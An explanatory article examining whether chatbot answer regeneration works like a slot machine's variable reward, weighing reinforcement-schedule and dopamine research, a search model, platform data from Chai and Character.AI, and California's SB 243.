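# Regenerating chatbot answers as a variable reward: the slot-machine comparison and its evidence

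## How regeneration works and what a variable reward is

Regeneration, or re-rolling, is a chatbot feature that lets a user ask for a new answer to the same message. The new answer replaces the old one or appears beside it. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually put the feature behind a button under the answer. Companion chatbots, which serve friendship, romance or roleplay, often use a sideways swipe. Users can't tell in advance whether the next answer will be better, so some researchers, including M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon in a 2025 conference paper, have compared the feature to the lever of a slot machine. The comparison draws on older research into how animals respond to unpredictable rewards, and on the idea that people can become addicted to activities as well as drugs.

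### Why the same message gives different answers

A chatbot runs on a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the conversation so far. The software draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Because the draw is random, the same message can produce different answers. SillyTavern is a program for roleplay with a model of the user's choice. Its user guide, *Chatting*, describes a panel that lists the alternative tokens at each point with their probabilities. A user can pick a different token, and the model then rewrites everything after it.

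A setting known as the temperature controls how widely the draws spread. The model gives each candidate token i a raw score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature. Take three candidates with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the favourite wins more often. At 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, and the long shot has a real chance. As the temperature approaches zero the software takes the top token every time, and regenerating would give much the same answer again.

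One different token early in an answer changes the probabilities of all the later ones, so two answers can diverge. How much they diverge depends on the task. When Case Western Reserve University added regeneration to its campus chatbot, it told users to expect different wording but similar meaning (CWRU, 2024). In a roleplay scene, where there is no single correct answer, one different early word can change the direction of the story.

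Operators can also generate several answers to each message, score them with a second model and show the user only the top one. Researchers at Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, tested such a system. In one set of tests, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, generated four answers each time. The user still gets a random answer, but the operator controls the odds of a good one and has raised them.

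### The button and the swipe

Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini users can regenerate only the latest answer and can then move between versions with arrows. ChatGPT's handling of earlier answers has changed more than once. In *Where are options for choosing better answers in ChatGPT?*, ZhurinovBeket complained that the previous answer was permanently lost, and a reply on the forum confirmed that "Try again" now overwrote it. The arrows were back by August 2026, though *Urgent regression* (2026) reports that they sometimes disappeared when the page reloaded. With the arrows, a user who regenerates loses only time, rather than giving up a known answer for an unknown one.

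Some regeneration options let users request a specific change or switch models instead of simply trying again. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* lists "Add Details" and "More Concise" next to "Try Again", and GitHub (2025) lets users of Copilot, its coding assistant, send the same prompt to a different model. Under Amazon's Cloudscape interface guidelines, regenerating an older answer also deletes every message after it, so the conversation restarts from there.

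In Character.AI, the best-known roleplay app, users swipe through alternative replies. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, covered a bug that threw people back to an earlier reply, usually the fourth, which suggests that the people complaining often went past four. A blogger at RoboRhythms' *Character AI Added a Daily Swipe Limit. Here Is What to Do* recalled spending eight or nine swipes on a single message to get something usable. That is one person's memory, and the heaviest users are the likeliest to write about swiping. (Character.AI has since announced caps on swipes for free users, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reported.)

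Irvine and colleagues assumed that users who ask for another reply found the first one unsatisfactory. That must often be right, but some users regenerate for other reasons. In *Bring back previous-version toggles after “Try again”*, ChamJohn5 wanted several versions side by side for creative writing, editing and coding. *Restore previous-version toggles after Retry / Try again in ChatGPT Web*, a request from a ChatGPT subscriber, adds translation and academic revision to those uses. A raw count of regenerations therefore combines people repairing a bad answer, people collecting drafts, and people who just want to see what comes next, and only the last group looks much like gamblers.

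### Fixed and variable ratios

A schedule of reinforcement is a rule that determines which actions earn a reward. *Schedules of Reinforcement* (Ferster and Skinner, 1957), the classic work from B. F. Skinner's pigeon laboratory at Harvard, defined a fixed-ratio schedule as one that rewards an animal after a set number of responses, counted from the last reward. On "FR 100", every hundredth peck brings food. On a variable-ratio schedule the required number changes unpredictably around a chosen average, so on "VR 100" food might follow 3 pecks, then 170, then 90. Interval schedules reward the first peck after a certain time has passed, however many pecks came before.

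The experimenters kept their pigeons hungry, typically at about 80% of normal weight, and recorded every peck at a lighted key. They usually put two birds on a schedule and judged the results by eye, without statistics.

Both kinds of ratio produced fast pecking. A bird on FR 200 pecked 3.5 to 4 times a second once it started, but after each reward it paused for a few seconds to more than a minute. A bird on VR 110 kept up about 4 pecks a second with few pauses. So the unpredictable schedule mostly removed the pause after the reward and had little effect on how fast the bird pecked.

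The most direct comparison came from moving birds from VR 360 to FR 360, which kept the average number of pecks per food delivery the same. Long pauses appeared within a few sessions. In the last 70 minutes of its third session on the fixed ratio, one bird pecked only 250 times and never finished the final run. Returning to the variable ratio restored the high rates. The other bird never sustained a high rate, even on VR 360, and pecked in bursts separated by pauses of 10 to 70 seconds.

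On any ratio schedule, faster pecking brings food sooner, and more frequent food alone might explain the fast pecking. Ferster and Skinner tested this by wiring two boxes together. The first bird worked on a variable ratio, and each time it earned food, the second bird's next peck also produced food. Both birds got food equally often, but only the first could get it sooner by pecking faster. By the fourth session, the first bird averaged 2 to 3 pecks a second and the second slightly under 1. But by session 29, the first bird was pecking in bursts of about 75 with pauses of one to two minutes, or 0.5 to 0.9 pecks a second overall, close to its partner's rate. A second pair did not show even the early difference. Its variable-ratio bird slowed down until it stopped earning food, and after a restart the two birds pecked at about the same overall rate.

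The original records of variable-ratio schedules also show less persistence after the rewards stop than the schedules' reputation suggests. After variable-ratio training, birds made roughly 3,000 to 8,000 pecks before their rate collapsed. Ferster and Skinner described this as "fairly rapid extinction" and contrasted it with a bird that made 18,000 pecks after a variable-interval schedule. Fixed ratios seemed to produce even less persistence: a bird trained on FR 170 made about 2,500 pecks in three long runs, and one with a short history on FR 60 had almost stopped after 20 minutes. But the birds differed too much in training and in the size of the ratio for these numbers to settle whether variable ratios produce more persistence than fixed ones. Raw peck counts also overstate persistence when rewards were already rare in training, since a bird on VR 173 that makes 5,000 unrewarded pecks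 has missed only about 29 rewards.

### Dopamine and uncertain rewards

The other half of the slot-machine analogy concerns dopamine, a chemical messenger that brain cells use in learning about rewards. In a 2003 experiment, neurophysiologists recorded from 188 dopamine neurons, one at a time, while showing two macaque monkeys pictures on a screen. Each picture appeared for two seconds and signaled a fixed chance of a sip of syrup at the end: 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%.

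They found two patterns. The first was a brief burst of activity. When syrup arrived, the burst was larger the less likely the syrup had been, and a fully expected sip produced little or no response. This fits the view that these neurons signal the gap between the expected and the actual reward. The second pattern, which was new, was a slow rise in activity during the wait. It was strongest when the chance of syrup was 50%, weaker at 25% and 75%, and absent when the outcome was certain. At 50%, 29% of the neurons showed a significant rise before the moment of reward, compared with 9% at 100%. In one group of neurons, the average rate went from 2.5 to 3.9 impulses a second. The rise was also larger when more syrup was at stake.

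The researchers suggested that this rise might contribute to the appeal of gambling, but their experiment could not test that hypothesis. The monkeys' behaviour had no effect on whether they received syrup, so the recordings contain no information about whether uncertainty makes an animal try again.

The pigeon experiments measured behaviour very closely, but in hungry birds in a bare box, and hunger mattered a great deal. When Ferster and Skinner let two birds on FR 110 (one reward per 110 pecks) regain weight, the pauses after each reward grew until the birds hardly pecked. On variable ratios, a bird stopped pecking altogether if the average number of pecks required for food rose too far. Textbooks nonetheless apply the results to humans. Macmillan's figure caption *Intermittent reinforcement schedules* extends the patterns to people, although the curves above it come from Skinner's pigeons.

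A high response rate also does not amount to addiction. A pigeon that pecks for food is behaving sensibly. In *Co-Creative Vulnerability*, Morgan and Ackerman treat operant conditioning, learning from the consequences of one's actions, as a neutral process that can also build healthy habits. They describe addiction as behavior that continues despite harm. They do place the two on one spectrum and worry about milder losses of control, but that view needs testing, and the pigeon and monkey experiments cannot test it.

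### A worked example

Suppose that each answer has a 0.2 chance of pleasing the user, whatever came before. The average wait is then 1/0.2 = 5 draws, counting the original answer as the first. Most users wait less than the average, with 59% getting a pleasing answer within four draws, but 11% see ten failures in a row (0.8 to the tenth power is about 0.107). After those ten failures, the next draw still has a 0.2 chance of success, and the average wait is still five more draws.

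Ferster and Skinner's arrangement was slightly different. They built VR 360 from a shuffled list of numbers between 1 and 720, so a bird that had pecked 700 times without food was certain to get some within the next 20 pecks. The chatbot user in the example has no such guarantee, because the chance is the same on every try. Psychologists call this a random-ratio schedule, and it is the better model of a slot machine.

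If the operator used a scoring model that could always pick a pleasing answer out of four whenever there was one, the first answer shown would please the user 59% of the time, and the average wait would drop to 1.7 draws.

The weakest assumption is that every message has the same chance of success. If half of all messages have a 0.4 chance per draw and the other half have none, because the model lacks the knowledge or the request is unclear, the average is still 0.2. But after ten failures, there is a more than 99% chance that the message is one that can't succeed, and the next draw has only about a 0.2% chance of success. The failures haven't changed the model, but they give the user evidence that the message is unlikely to work, so rewording it makes more sense than regenerating again. Slot machine players have no equivalent option.

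### Dark patterns and behavioural addiction

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users into acting for the operator's benefit and against their own interest. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. A typical example is a subscription that takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel. Frequent use alone doesn't make a design a dark pattern. A writer who regenerates a paragraph six times and likes the sixth version has a paragraph they can use after a minute's effort.

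Compulsive use means use that a person struggles to reduce although it harms other parts of life. It is not a clinical diagnosis. For the stronger claim of addiction, researchers often turn to the psychologist Mark Griffiths, who proposed six components that behavioural addictions share with addictions to drugs:

- Salience: the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour.
- Mood modification: the person uses it to get a high, to calm down or to escape.
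- Tolerance: the person needs more and more of it for the same effect.
- Withdrawal: stopping or cutting down makes the person feel bad.
- Conflict: it clashes with relationships, work or the person's own wishes.
- Relapse: the person falls back into the old pattern after a period of control.

Griffiths requires all six criteria before he calls a behaviour an addiction. Researchers could find at most hints of tolerance or relapse in a log of button presses. The other four depend on how the person feels and what happens away from the screen, so researchers have to ask the person about them.

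## Shen and Yoon's argument and its premises

M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon of the University of British Columbia published *The Dark Addiction Patterns of Current AI Chatbot Interfaces* at CHI 2025, the main conference on human-computer interaction. It is a seven-page paper from the conference's extended abstracts, and its argument is theoretical. Shen and Yoon matched features of chatbot interfaces to existing findings about dopamine, but did not measure dopamine in chatbot users. The details and quotations below are second-hand, from *Sycophancy and Addiction* (2026), a set of online research notes. Shen and Yoon describe four patterns:

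- Non-deterministic responses: answers vary, which creates "reward uncertainty". Shen and Yoon argue that this tends to increase dopamine release, as a slot machine does.
- Immediate and visual presentation: text that fades in or appears word by word acts as a cue that a reward is coming, like the graphics on a slot machine.
- Notifications: an email from a chatbot gives users the impression that it wants to talk and cares about them, and this triggers a dopamine response.
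- Empathetic and agreeable responses: users feel understood, and these "social rewards" can activate dopamine neurons and bring them back for more.

Regeneration would come under non-deterministic responses, but the quoted passages concern variation between answers in general and do not mention a regenerate button or a swipe. The short summary of the paper in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Yoon co-wrote, does not mention them either.

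In the general version of the argument, every message to a chatbot is like a pull of a slot machine's lever, because the user never knows how good the reply will be. But the same uncertainty exists with email, web searches and conversations with friends, so it can't explain on its own why chatbots would be addictive. Regeneration is much closer to a slot machine, because the user sends the same message again and only chance changes the reply.

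The dopamine evidence supports the argument only in part. In the monkey recordings, the slow rise in activity was strongest when the chance of syrup was 50%. If that carries over to people, a chatbot that pleases its user nearly every time should produce little of it. This creates a tension within Shen and Yoon's list, since an agreeable chatbot is a reliable source of reward and a slot machine is an unreliable one. A reply can be flattering every time and still vary in wit or plot, so one product can have both features. But they are different explanations of why someone keeps chatting, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. (In the later study, which used Reddit posts about chatbot addiction, Shen and colleagues had categories for agreeableness and instant feedback but none for varying answers.)

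### Five premises

Spelled out for regeneration, the slot-machine argument needs five premises:

1. Answers to the same message vary unpredictably in how much they please the user.
2. Another draw costs almost nothing.
3. People keep repeating an action whose reward is unpredictable.
4. The repetition becomes compulsive.
5. The operator gains from it.

The argument depends on answers varying in value, not just in wording. A user who already has a correct answer to a factual question gains little from a second one, but a regenerated turn in a story may be much better or worse than the one before. The premise is therefore strongest for companion chatbots and for creative work on general-purpose chatbots.

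Draws are also cheap. Many chatbots charge nothing for another draw within their usage limits, so the user mainly spends time reading the result. At 240 words a minute, a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds, while a two-line roleplay reply takes a few seconds. The low price both strengthens and weakens the comparison with gambling. Slot machines do much of their harm by taking the player's money, which free draws can't do, though they can still take up someone's evening.

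Some evidence for the claim about repetition comes from people as well as pigeons. Luxi Shen (a different Shen), Christopher Hsee and Joachim Talloen gave members of a running club points for each lap. Runners who didn't know how many points they would get ran more laps than runners with a guaranteed five points, even though the uncertain deal was worth less. The researchers attributed this sort of effect to "the pleasure of uncertainty resolution". They also proposed bottle-recycling machines that pay varying refunds, according to Chicago Booth's *Uncertainty Can Improve Motivation*.

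The running experiment is closer to regeneration than the pigeon experiments are, because each lap earned something and only the amount varied. But a user who has just received a good answer usually has what they wanted and moves on to the next message instead of regenerating, whereas a runner who has just earned a large reward can earn another by running another lap, and a pigeon that has just eaten can peck for more.

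The step from repetition to compulsion has the least support. Nothing in the running experiment suggests that the extra laps harmed anyone, and the researchers recommended the technique as a way to encourage useful habits. Even for gambling disorder, the best-established behavioural addiction, researchers have a limited understanding of what makes gambling addictive. Unpredictable reward is a leading candidate, but slot machines combine it with money, rapid play and the hope of winning back losses. Of those other features, a regenerate button has at most the rapid play.

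Whether the operator gains from regeneration depends on how it makes money. An app that sells advertising or subscriptions benefits when users stay longer, but it also has to pay for the computing power behind every regenerated answer. If a subscriber pays a flat fee, extra answers only add to the operator's costs unless they keep that person subscribed. Character.AI's cap on swipes for free users would make little sense if each swipe were profitable in itself, though the cap may also push heavy swipers to pay. Chai Research tried to keep users by giving them better answers. Its practice of generating four answers and showing the best one is hard to reconcile with wanting more regeneration, since it makes users less likely to need another answer.

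### Regeneration as ordinary search

A simpler explanation for repeated regeneration is that users are looking for a good answer and stop when they find one. People shop for flats and second-hand cars in the same way, and economists have a standard model for this behaviour.

Suppose that a user rates answers on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that each draw costs 0.02 on the same scale. The app keeps the old answers, so the user can always go back to the best one. If the best answer so far has value r, the next draw beats it with probability 1 − r, and the average improvement when it does is (1 − r)/2. The expected gain from one more draw is therefore

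(1 − r)² / 2

The user should keep drawing as long as the expected gain from another draw exceeds its cost. At a cost of 0.02, the threshold r is 0.8. One answer in five is better than that, so the user draws 5 times on average. If the cost falls to 0.005, the threshold rises to 0.9 and the average to 10 draws. In general, the average number of draws is 1/√(2c), where c is the cost, so cutting the cost to a quarter doubles the average.

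In the first case the user gets an answer worth 0.9 on average, minus 0.1 for the draws, for a net value of 0.8. Taking the first answer would have given 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48. So regenerating is well worth it, and long runs are normal. As in the earlier worked example, about 11% of searches take more than ten draws, even though this user has no compulsion and makes no mistakes. A log that shows someone regenerating fifteen times is therefore weak evidence of either.

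The average spin of a slot machine loses money, so in the same model the best number of spins is zero. Anyone who keeps playing must have some other reason, such as enjoyment or compulsion, whereas the model can explain regeneration without one.

The model assumes that users know how good the answers tend to be and count their time correctly, and real users may do neither. Suppose someone values the time each draw takes at 0.005 when it is really worth 0.02. They will regenerate twice as often as they should, drawing 10 times on average instead of 5, but their net value will fall only slightly, from 0.8 to 0.75. There is a lot of room for mild overuse like this between sensible search and compulsive use.

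The model leaves out users' ability to edit their message. A user who rewrites the request after three poor answers is plainly searching, but one who never does may be compulsive, lazy or unsure what to ask for.

Randomness is also useful. A writer who wants ten different opening lines needs a model whose answers vary. The regenerate button depends on that randomness, so the button is poor evidence that an operator chose unpredictable answers to keep people on the app.

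### Telling compulsion from search

Three kinds of observation could help to separate the two explanations, though each needs some care.

One is whether users regenerate after a good answer. In the search model, users stop once an answer is above their threshold, so the model doesn't predict that someone who rates an answer 0.95 will regenerate it. But people who collect drafts often do this. A newcomer may too, because a surprisingly good answer can suggest that even better ones are available. Researchers would need to ask users for ratings and for their purpose, then look for people who keep regenerating after an answer they are happy with, even though they don't want the extra ones.

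Another test, similar to withholding food from a trained pigeon, is whether users persist when quality collapses. If the best possible answer falls from 1 to 0.1 while each draw still subtracts 0.02 from the user's net gain, a user who knew this would draw only 1.6 times on average, down from 5. Noticing the change shouldn't take long, because three answers in a row below 0.1 would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance before the drop. Someone who keeps pressing the button for another twenty draws, without changing the message or the model, looks much more like a gambler.

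Researchers could also vary unpredictability while holding average quality fixed, but this alone wouldn't separate the explanations. If people regenerated more when answers varied more, the result would fit both, because searchers also have more to gain from looking for a good answer when answers differ more. For example, if answers range from 0.25 to 0.75 instead of from 0 to 1, the average is still 0.5, but when each draw subtracts 0.02 from the payoff, the best policy takes about 3.5 draws instead of 5.

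A better design would copy Ferster and Skinner's comparison of fixed and variable ratios. One group would get a good answer on every fifth draw and would know this. The other would have a 0.2 chance on each draw. Both groups would need five draws per good answer on average, so a searcher would have no reason to prefer the random arrangement. If anything, searchers should persist more in the fixed one, because after four failures they know the next draw will succeed. If users persisted more in the random arrangement, unpredictability would be the likely cause. That would support the premise about repetition, but researchers would still have to show harm before calling the behaviour compulsive.

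### Is regeneration a dark pattern?

The fullest list of dark patterns for chatbots comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit in Washington. In *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) describe 37 patterns, and regeneration is not one of them. The closest is "Variable Rewards", which is grouped with infinite scrolling and gamification among features that compromise autonomy for the sake of engagement. Joshi and colleagues observe that chatbots are unpredictable by nature and argue that an operator could amplify this, for instance by making responses more random.

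Joshi and colleagues' list of dark patterns adds little independent support to the slot-machine comparison, because they cite Shen and Yoon for the dopamine claim. Their method also limits what the list can establish. They collected dark patterns from research on other technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. They found one example of gamification, Replika's rewards for logging in every day. For variable rewards, they describe a possible design but name no product that uses it.

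Shen and Yoon count a pattern as dark even if nobody intended it, so an operator's innocent motives would not rule one out. The design must still work against the user, though, and an ordinary regenerate button doesn't obviously do that. The user decides when to press it and can usually ignore it without losing anything.

Regeneration would be much harder to defend if an operator deliberately showed a weaker answer first so that users pressed the button more often, or gave poor free answers and then sold extra regenerations. The second case would fit the taxonomy under "Free Experience Underpowered", a pattern from video games in which the free version is deliberately made worse. In both cases the complaint would be about what the operator did to the answers, not about the button.

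### California's SB 243

California lawmakers came close to banning unpredictable rewards from chatbots. State senator Steve Padilla's bill SB 243, introduced in January 2025, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". In Skinner's terms, these are variable-interval and variable-ratio schedules. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis, *SB 243* (2025), described the clause as a ban on rewards "on a variable reinforcement schedule". The clause would also have required operators to prevent chatbots from encouraging more engagement or use.

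The clause at first protected only minors, but later amendments extended it to all users of companion chatbots, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) show. The clause was still in the bill when the Senate passed it 28 to 5 in June.

Whether the clause would have covered a regenerate button depends on what counts as a reward, and the key definitions listed by the committees don't include that word. If a pleasing answer is a reward, the clause applies, because a user who swipes until one appears gets a reward after an inconsistent number of actions. But on that reading it also applies to ordinary conversation, since any message may or may not get a pleasing reply. Operators would then have had to make their chatbots much less random or argue that doing so was not a reasonable step.

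Legislators seem to have had something narrower in mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025) illustrates the clause with an unsolicited message such as "I miss you", which is close to the notifications Shen and Yoon discuss but has little to do with regeneration. The bill also limited lawsuits to people who had suffered an injury, so a user suing over the regenerate button would have had to show actual harm.

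The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the clause on free-speech grounds. It argued that the state would need a compelling interest and a narrowly written rule, and that chatbot addiction was not clearly serious enough to justify restricting what all adults could use. The trade groups that opposed the bill in July had objected mainly to other parts, including its definition of a companion chatbot and its audit requirements.

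The Assembly's amendments of 4 September removed the reward clause and the audits. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 243* (2025), said the changes significantly narrowed the bill but gave no reason for dropping the clause. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, and it became law on 13 October. The closest the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* (2025), comes to limiting prolonged use is a break reminder that operators must show at least every three hours to users they know to be minors.

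## What experiments and platform data show

The most detailed public numbers on regeneration come from Chai Research and date from 2023. Irvine and colleagues defined the retry rate as the share of a chatbot's answers that users regenerate at least once. An answer regenerated fifteen times counts the same as one regenerated once, so the retry rate does not show the long runs that would look most like gambling.

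### Chai's tests of better first answers

Chai treated every regenerated answer as a failure and tried to predict such failures. It trained a reward model, a small second language model that estimates from the conversation whether an answer will satisfy the user. Chai labelled the training answers as good or bad based on users' behaviour instead of paying people to rate them. For one version of the reward model, an answer counted as bad if the user regenerated it and good otherwise. For another, an answer counted as bad if the user stopped writing soon after it. For a third, an answer counted as good only if the user neither regenerated it nor left.

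The app then used the reward model for best-of-N selection, showing each user only the top-scoring answer out of N, usually four.

Chai randomly assigned users to the plain chatbot or the same chatbot with a reward model. In tests that usually lasted twelve hours, the reward model trained on retries made conversations 21% longer, and the one trained on endings made them 51% longer. The paper's abstract gives a gain of up to 70%. That figure may combine the 51% with a further 14% that Chai got by drawing sixteen answers instead of four, since the two gains compound to about 72%.

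A longer test followed new users for thirty days. Chai's retention tests had at least 10,000 people in each group. The changes below are relative to the chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
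| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The model trained to avoid retries barely lengthened conversations, yet it raised retention about twice as much as the model trained to keep people writing. In all three groups, users regenerated less and were more likely to come back. This weakens the case that regenerating answers is what hooks people, but doesn't refute it. The reward models also improved the answers, which could have brought back more users than the drop in regenerations drove away. The result fits better with the later Reddit study by Shen and colleagues, who saw getting exactly what one wants with little effort as central to reported addiction.

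Chai's retry rate fell by about 8%, much less than perfect selection would predict. In the earlier example with a 0.2 chance per draw, a perfect choice among four answers cuts the average from 5 draws to 1.7, and the share of disappointing first answers from 80% to 41%. If users regenerate every disappointing answer, the retry rate should roughly halve. The selector was certainly imperfect, since it was a tiny model by today's standards. But some users may also have been regenerating for reasons that a better first answer doesn't remove, such as curiosity about where else a scene could go.

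A 0.2 chance is probably too low for this app. Chai asked users to rate 5% of answers, and 84% of the ratings it received were the maximum four stars. Users who chose to rate may have been unusually happy, but a chatbot that pleases its users anywhere near that often is a much more reliable source of reward than a slot machine.

Selection also costs the operator money. In the 0.2 example, the operator generates an average of 6.8 answers to show the user 1.7, compared with generating 5 when the user does all the re-rolling.

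Chai's averages provide little information about the heaviest users. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer, while about one in a thousand had more than 5,000. These extreme cases made the average unstable, so Irvine and colleagues left conversations of more than 100 messages out of their measure of conversation length. That was sensible for a test of chatbot quality, but it excluded the people most likely to have a problem.

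Chai reported changes in its retry rate but not the rate itself, and no operator appears to have published a newer figure. Outsiders could estimate Chai's rate from the 50 million partial conversations it released, each marked to show whether the user had regenerated the final answer. There seem to be no public figures for how often people regenerate answers in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Character.AI.

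### Character.AI's limits on swipes

In March 2026 Character.AI announced on its Discord server that it would cap free users' use of swipes, the playback feature, and the button that makes a character continue speaking. It attributed the caps to infrastructure costs, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Replying to a reviewer on Google Play's *Character AI* page that month, the company also explained its advertisements by saying that millions of daily chats are expensive to run.

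By 18 March some free Character.AI users were seeing a notice that they had used up their daily swipes. Users widely repeated a figure of ten a day, but PiunikaWeb found no confirmation of it. *Change record* (2026), from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, shows that in June Character.AI added a version of its limit notice that gives no number.

Free users who reach the cap can get past it by subscribing to c.ai+, which includes unlimited swipes, or by spending Charms, an in-app currency. Users can earn Charms through daily check-ins and quests (Anderson, 2025, *Character.ai Launches Charms to Enhance User Experience*).

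Charging for regenerations gives people who are searching for a good answer a reason to stop sooner. In the search model from the previous section, quadrupling the cost of a draw halves the average number of draws. But for people who already struggle to stop, charging makes regeneration more like gambling, because they can now lose something of value on a random result. Loot boxes, which are paid random draws in video games, attract the same criticism. Users who pay to regenerate still can't win money or chase losses the way gamblers do.

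Character.AI's system is a mild case. Subscribers pay a flat fee, so swiping more doesn't increase their bill. A daily cap also interrupts long runs, though the app offers more swipes just when an impatient user most wants them. The Charms are arguably more worrying, because they reward people for coming back every day whether or not they have anything to write. To tell whether the system exploits compulsive users, researchers would need to know how unevenly people spend on extra swipes and whether the biggest spenders regret it. Character.AI does not appear to have published this data.

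Caveduck, another roleplay app, charges in-app currency for each pair of messages. According to its guide, a re-roll "still counts as one message", which is ambiguous but probably means that each regenerated answer costs as much as a new message. This pricing is closer to a slot machine's than Character.AI's subscription is, and it also gives users a stronger reason to edit their message before trying again.

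Some users angry about the changes at Character.AI have left or threatened to. 404 Media's *‘Lobotomized’: Character.AI Is Showing What AI Enshittification Looks Like* describes hundreds of complaints and several forums devoted to finding alternatives. One popular post was titled "I'm no longer addicted, I guess". The search model predicts that users will give up when quality falls, but these posts are poor evidence for it. Character.AI had also replaced popular models and added advertisements and content filters, so nobody can isolate the effect of the swipe cap, and people who quietly kept swiping had no reason to post.

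### Streaming and speed

Shen and Yoon's second pattern, "immediate and visual presentation", concerns how an answer appears on the screen. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides the best evidence on this, using an accidental experiment on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors send one message to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer.

From March 2026, the site saved money by reusing stored answers to opening messages. When a visitor sent a message that the same model had recently answered for someone else, the software chose at random between showing a stored answer and having the model write a new one. New answers appeared on the screen as the model wrote them. The developers had intended to imitate this streaming by releasing stored answers in small pieces, but a bug shortened the pauses. The typical stored answer filled the screen in 0.3 seconds,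 compared with 4.3 seconds for a new one.

Visitors liked the instant answers much less. Among answers to the same message, instant display lowered the chance of winning a decisive vote (one that wasn't a tie) by 25.8 percentage points. Because a new answer may differ from a stored one, Chen and colleagues also compared votes on 265 texts that were shown both ways. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they streamed and 29% when they appeared all at once. This comparison didn't rely on the random draw, but it rules out differences in wording as the cause. Voters even described the instant versions as less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect.

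Instant answers received fewer thumbs-up partly because they appeared beside an answer that was still streaming. When both answers appeared instantly, they still received fewer thumbs-up than streamed answers did, but the gap was about half as large. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell whether visitors thought more effort went into streamed answers or found them easier to read. The messages were also unusual because the test needed questions that people repeated word for word. Many were short, such as a request for the capital of France.

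Slow answers are often long answers to hard questions, so to measure the effect of waiting, Chen and colleagues compared each answer's time with what was normal for that model and length, and looked for delays caused by congestion. On compar:IA, doubling the wait lowered the chance that a user asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Among streamed answers, a longer wait made no detectable difference to the votes.

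The researchers also analyzed WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs. For each of 4.4 million replies, they checked whether the user sent another message. Because a reply can be slow when the question is difficult, they measured congestion by the delays other people experienced with the same model in the same hour. They then compared models within that hour, which removes anything that affected all users at once, such as the time of day. When congestion made a reply take roughly 2.7 times as long, users were 1.8 percentage points less likely to continue, compared with an average continuation rate of 39%. The effect was clearest for the older GPT-3.5 models and for replies later in a conversation. For first replies and for the GPT-4 generation, the congestion estimates were too uncertain to show an effect.

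In older tests at Chai, Irvine and colleagues also found that delays shortened conversations, by 3% when they added one second and by 6% when they added two.

"Immediate and visual presentation" therefore combines two features with different effects. Gradual display raised people's ratings of answers, and fast service made people somewhat more likely to continue. The most immediate answers had no gradual display and did badly in the votes. A test of Shen and Yoon's claim should vary the delay before an answer starts separately from the pace at which it appears.

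Neither result is evidence of addiction. Someone can judge an answer to be excellent and then close the window. Instant display had no detectable effect on whether visitors to compar:IA asked a follow-up question, even though it roughly halved a text's share of decisive wins. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure craving, dopamine or difficulty in stopping, so the votes can't show that streaming text works like the spinning reels of a slot machine. Speed is relevant to regeneration because faster answers shorten the wait for each re-roll. But both explanations predict more re-rolling when the wait is shorter. People also abandon slow web pages, and that isn't taken as evidence that fast ones are addictive.

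### Experiments on prolonged use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Questionnaires measured emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use that causes harm.

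People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial with higher dependence and more problematic use, even when the analysis adjusted for their scores at the start. They were also lonelier and socialised less. But the researchers assigned only the type of chatbot, and participants chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum. Heavy use may have made people dependent, or people prone to dependence may have used the chatbot more.

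The first version of the paper also reported differences between the assigned conditions, including less dependence among people using voice. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the conditions. It still reports a link between dependence and voluntary use, so the main finding about dependence is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised.

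The trial was also a weak test of compulsive use because few participants came close to it. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the required five, and the heaviest user averaged under 28. After the first week, the average score for problematic use was 1.2 on a scale that starts at 1. Most participants had never used a companion chatbot.

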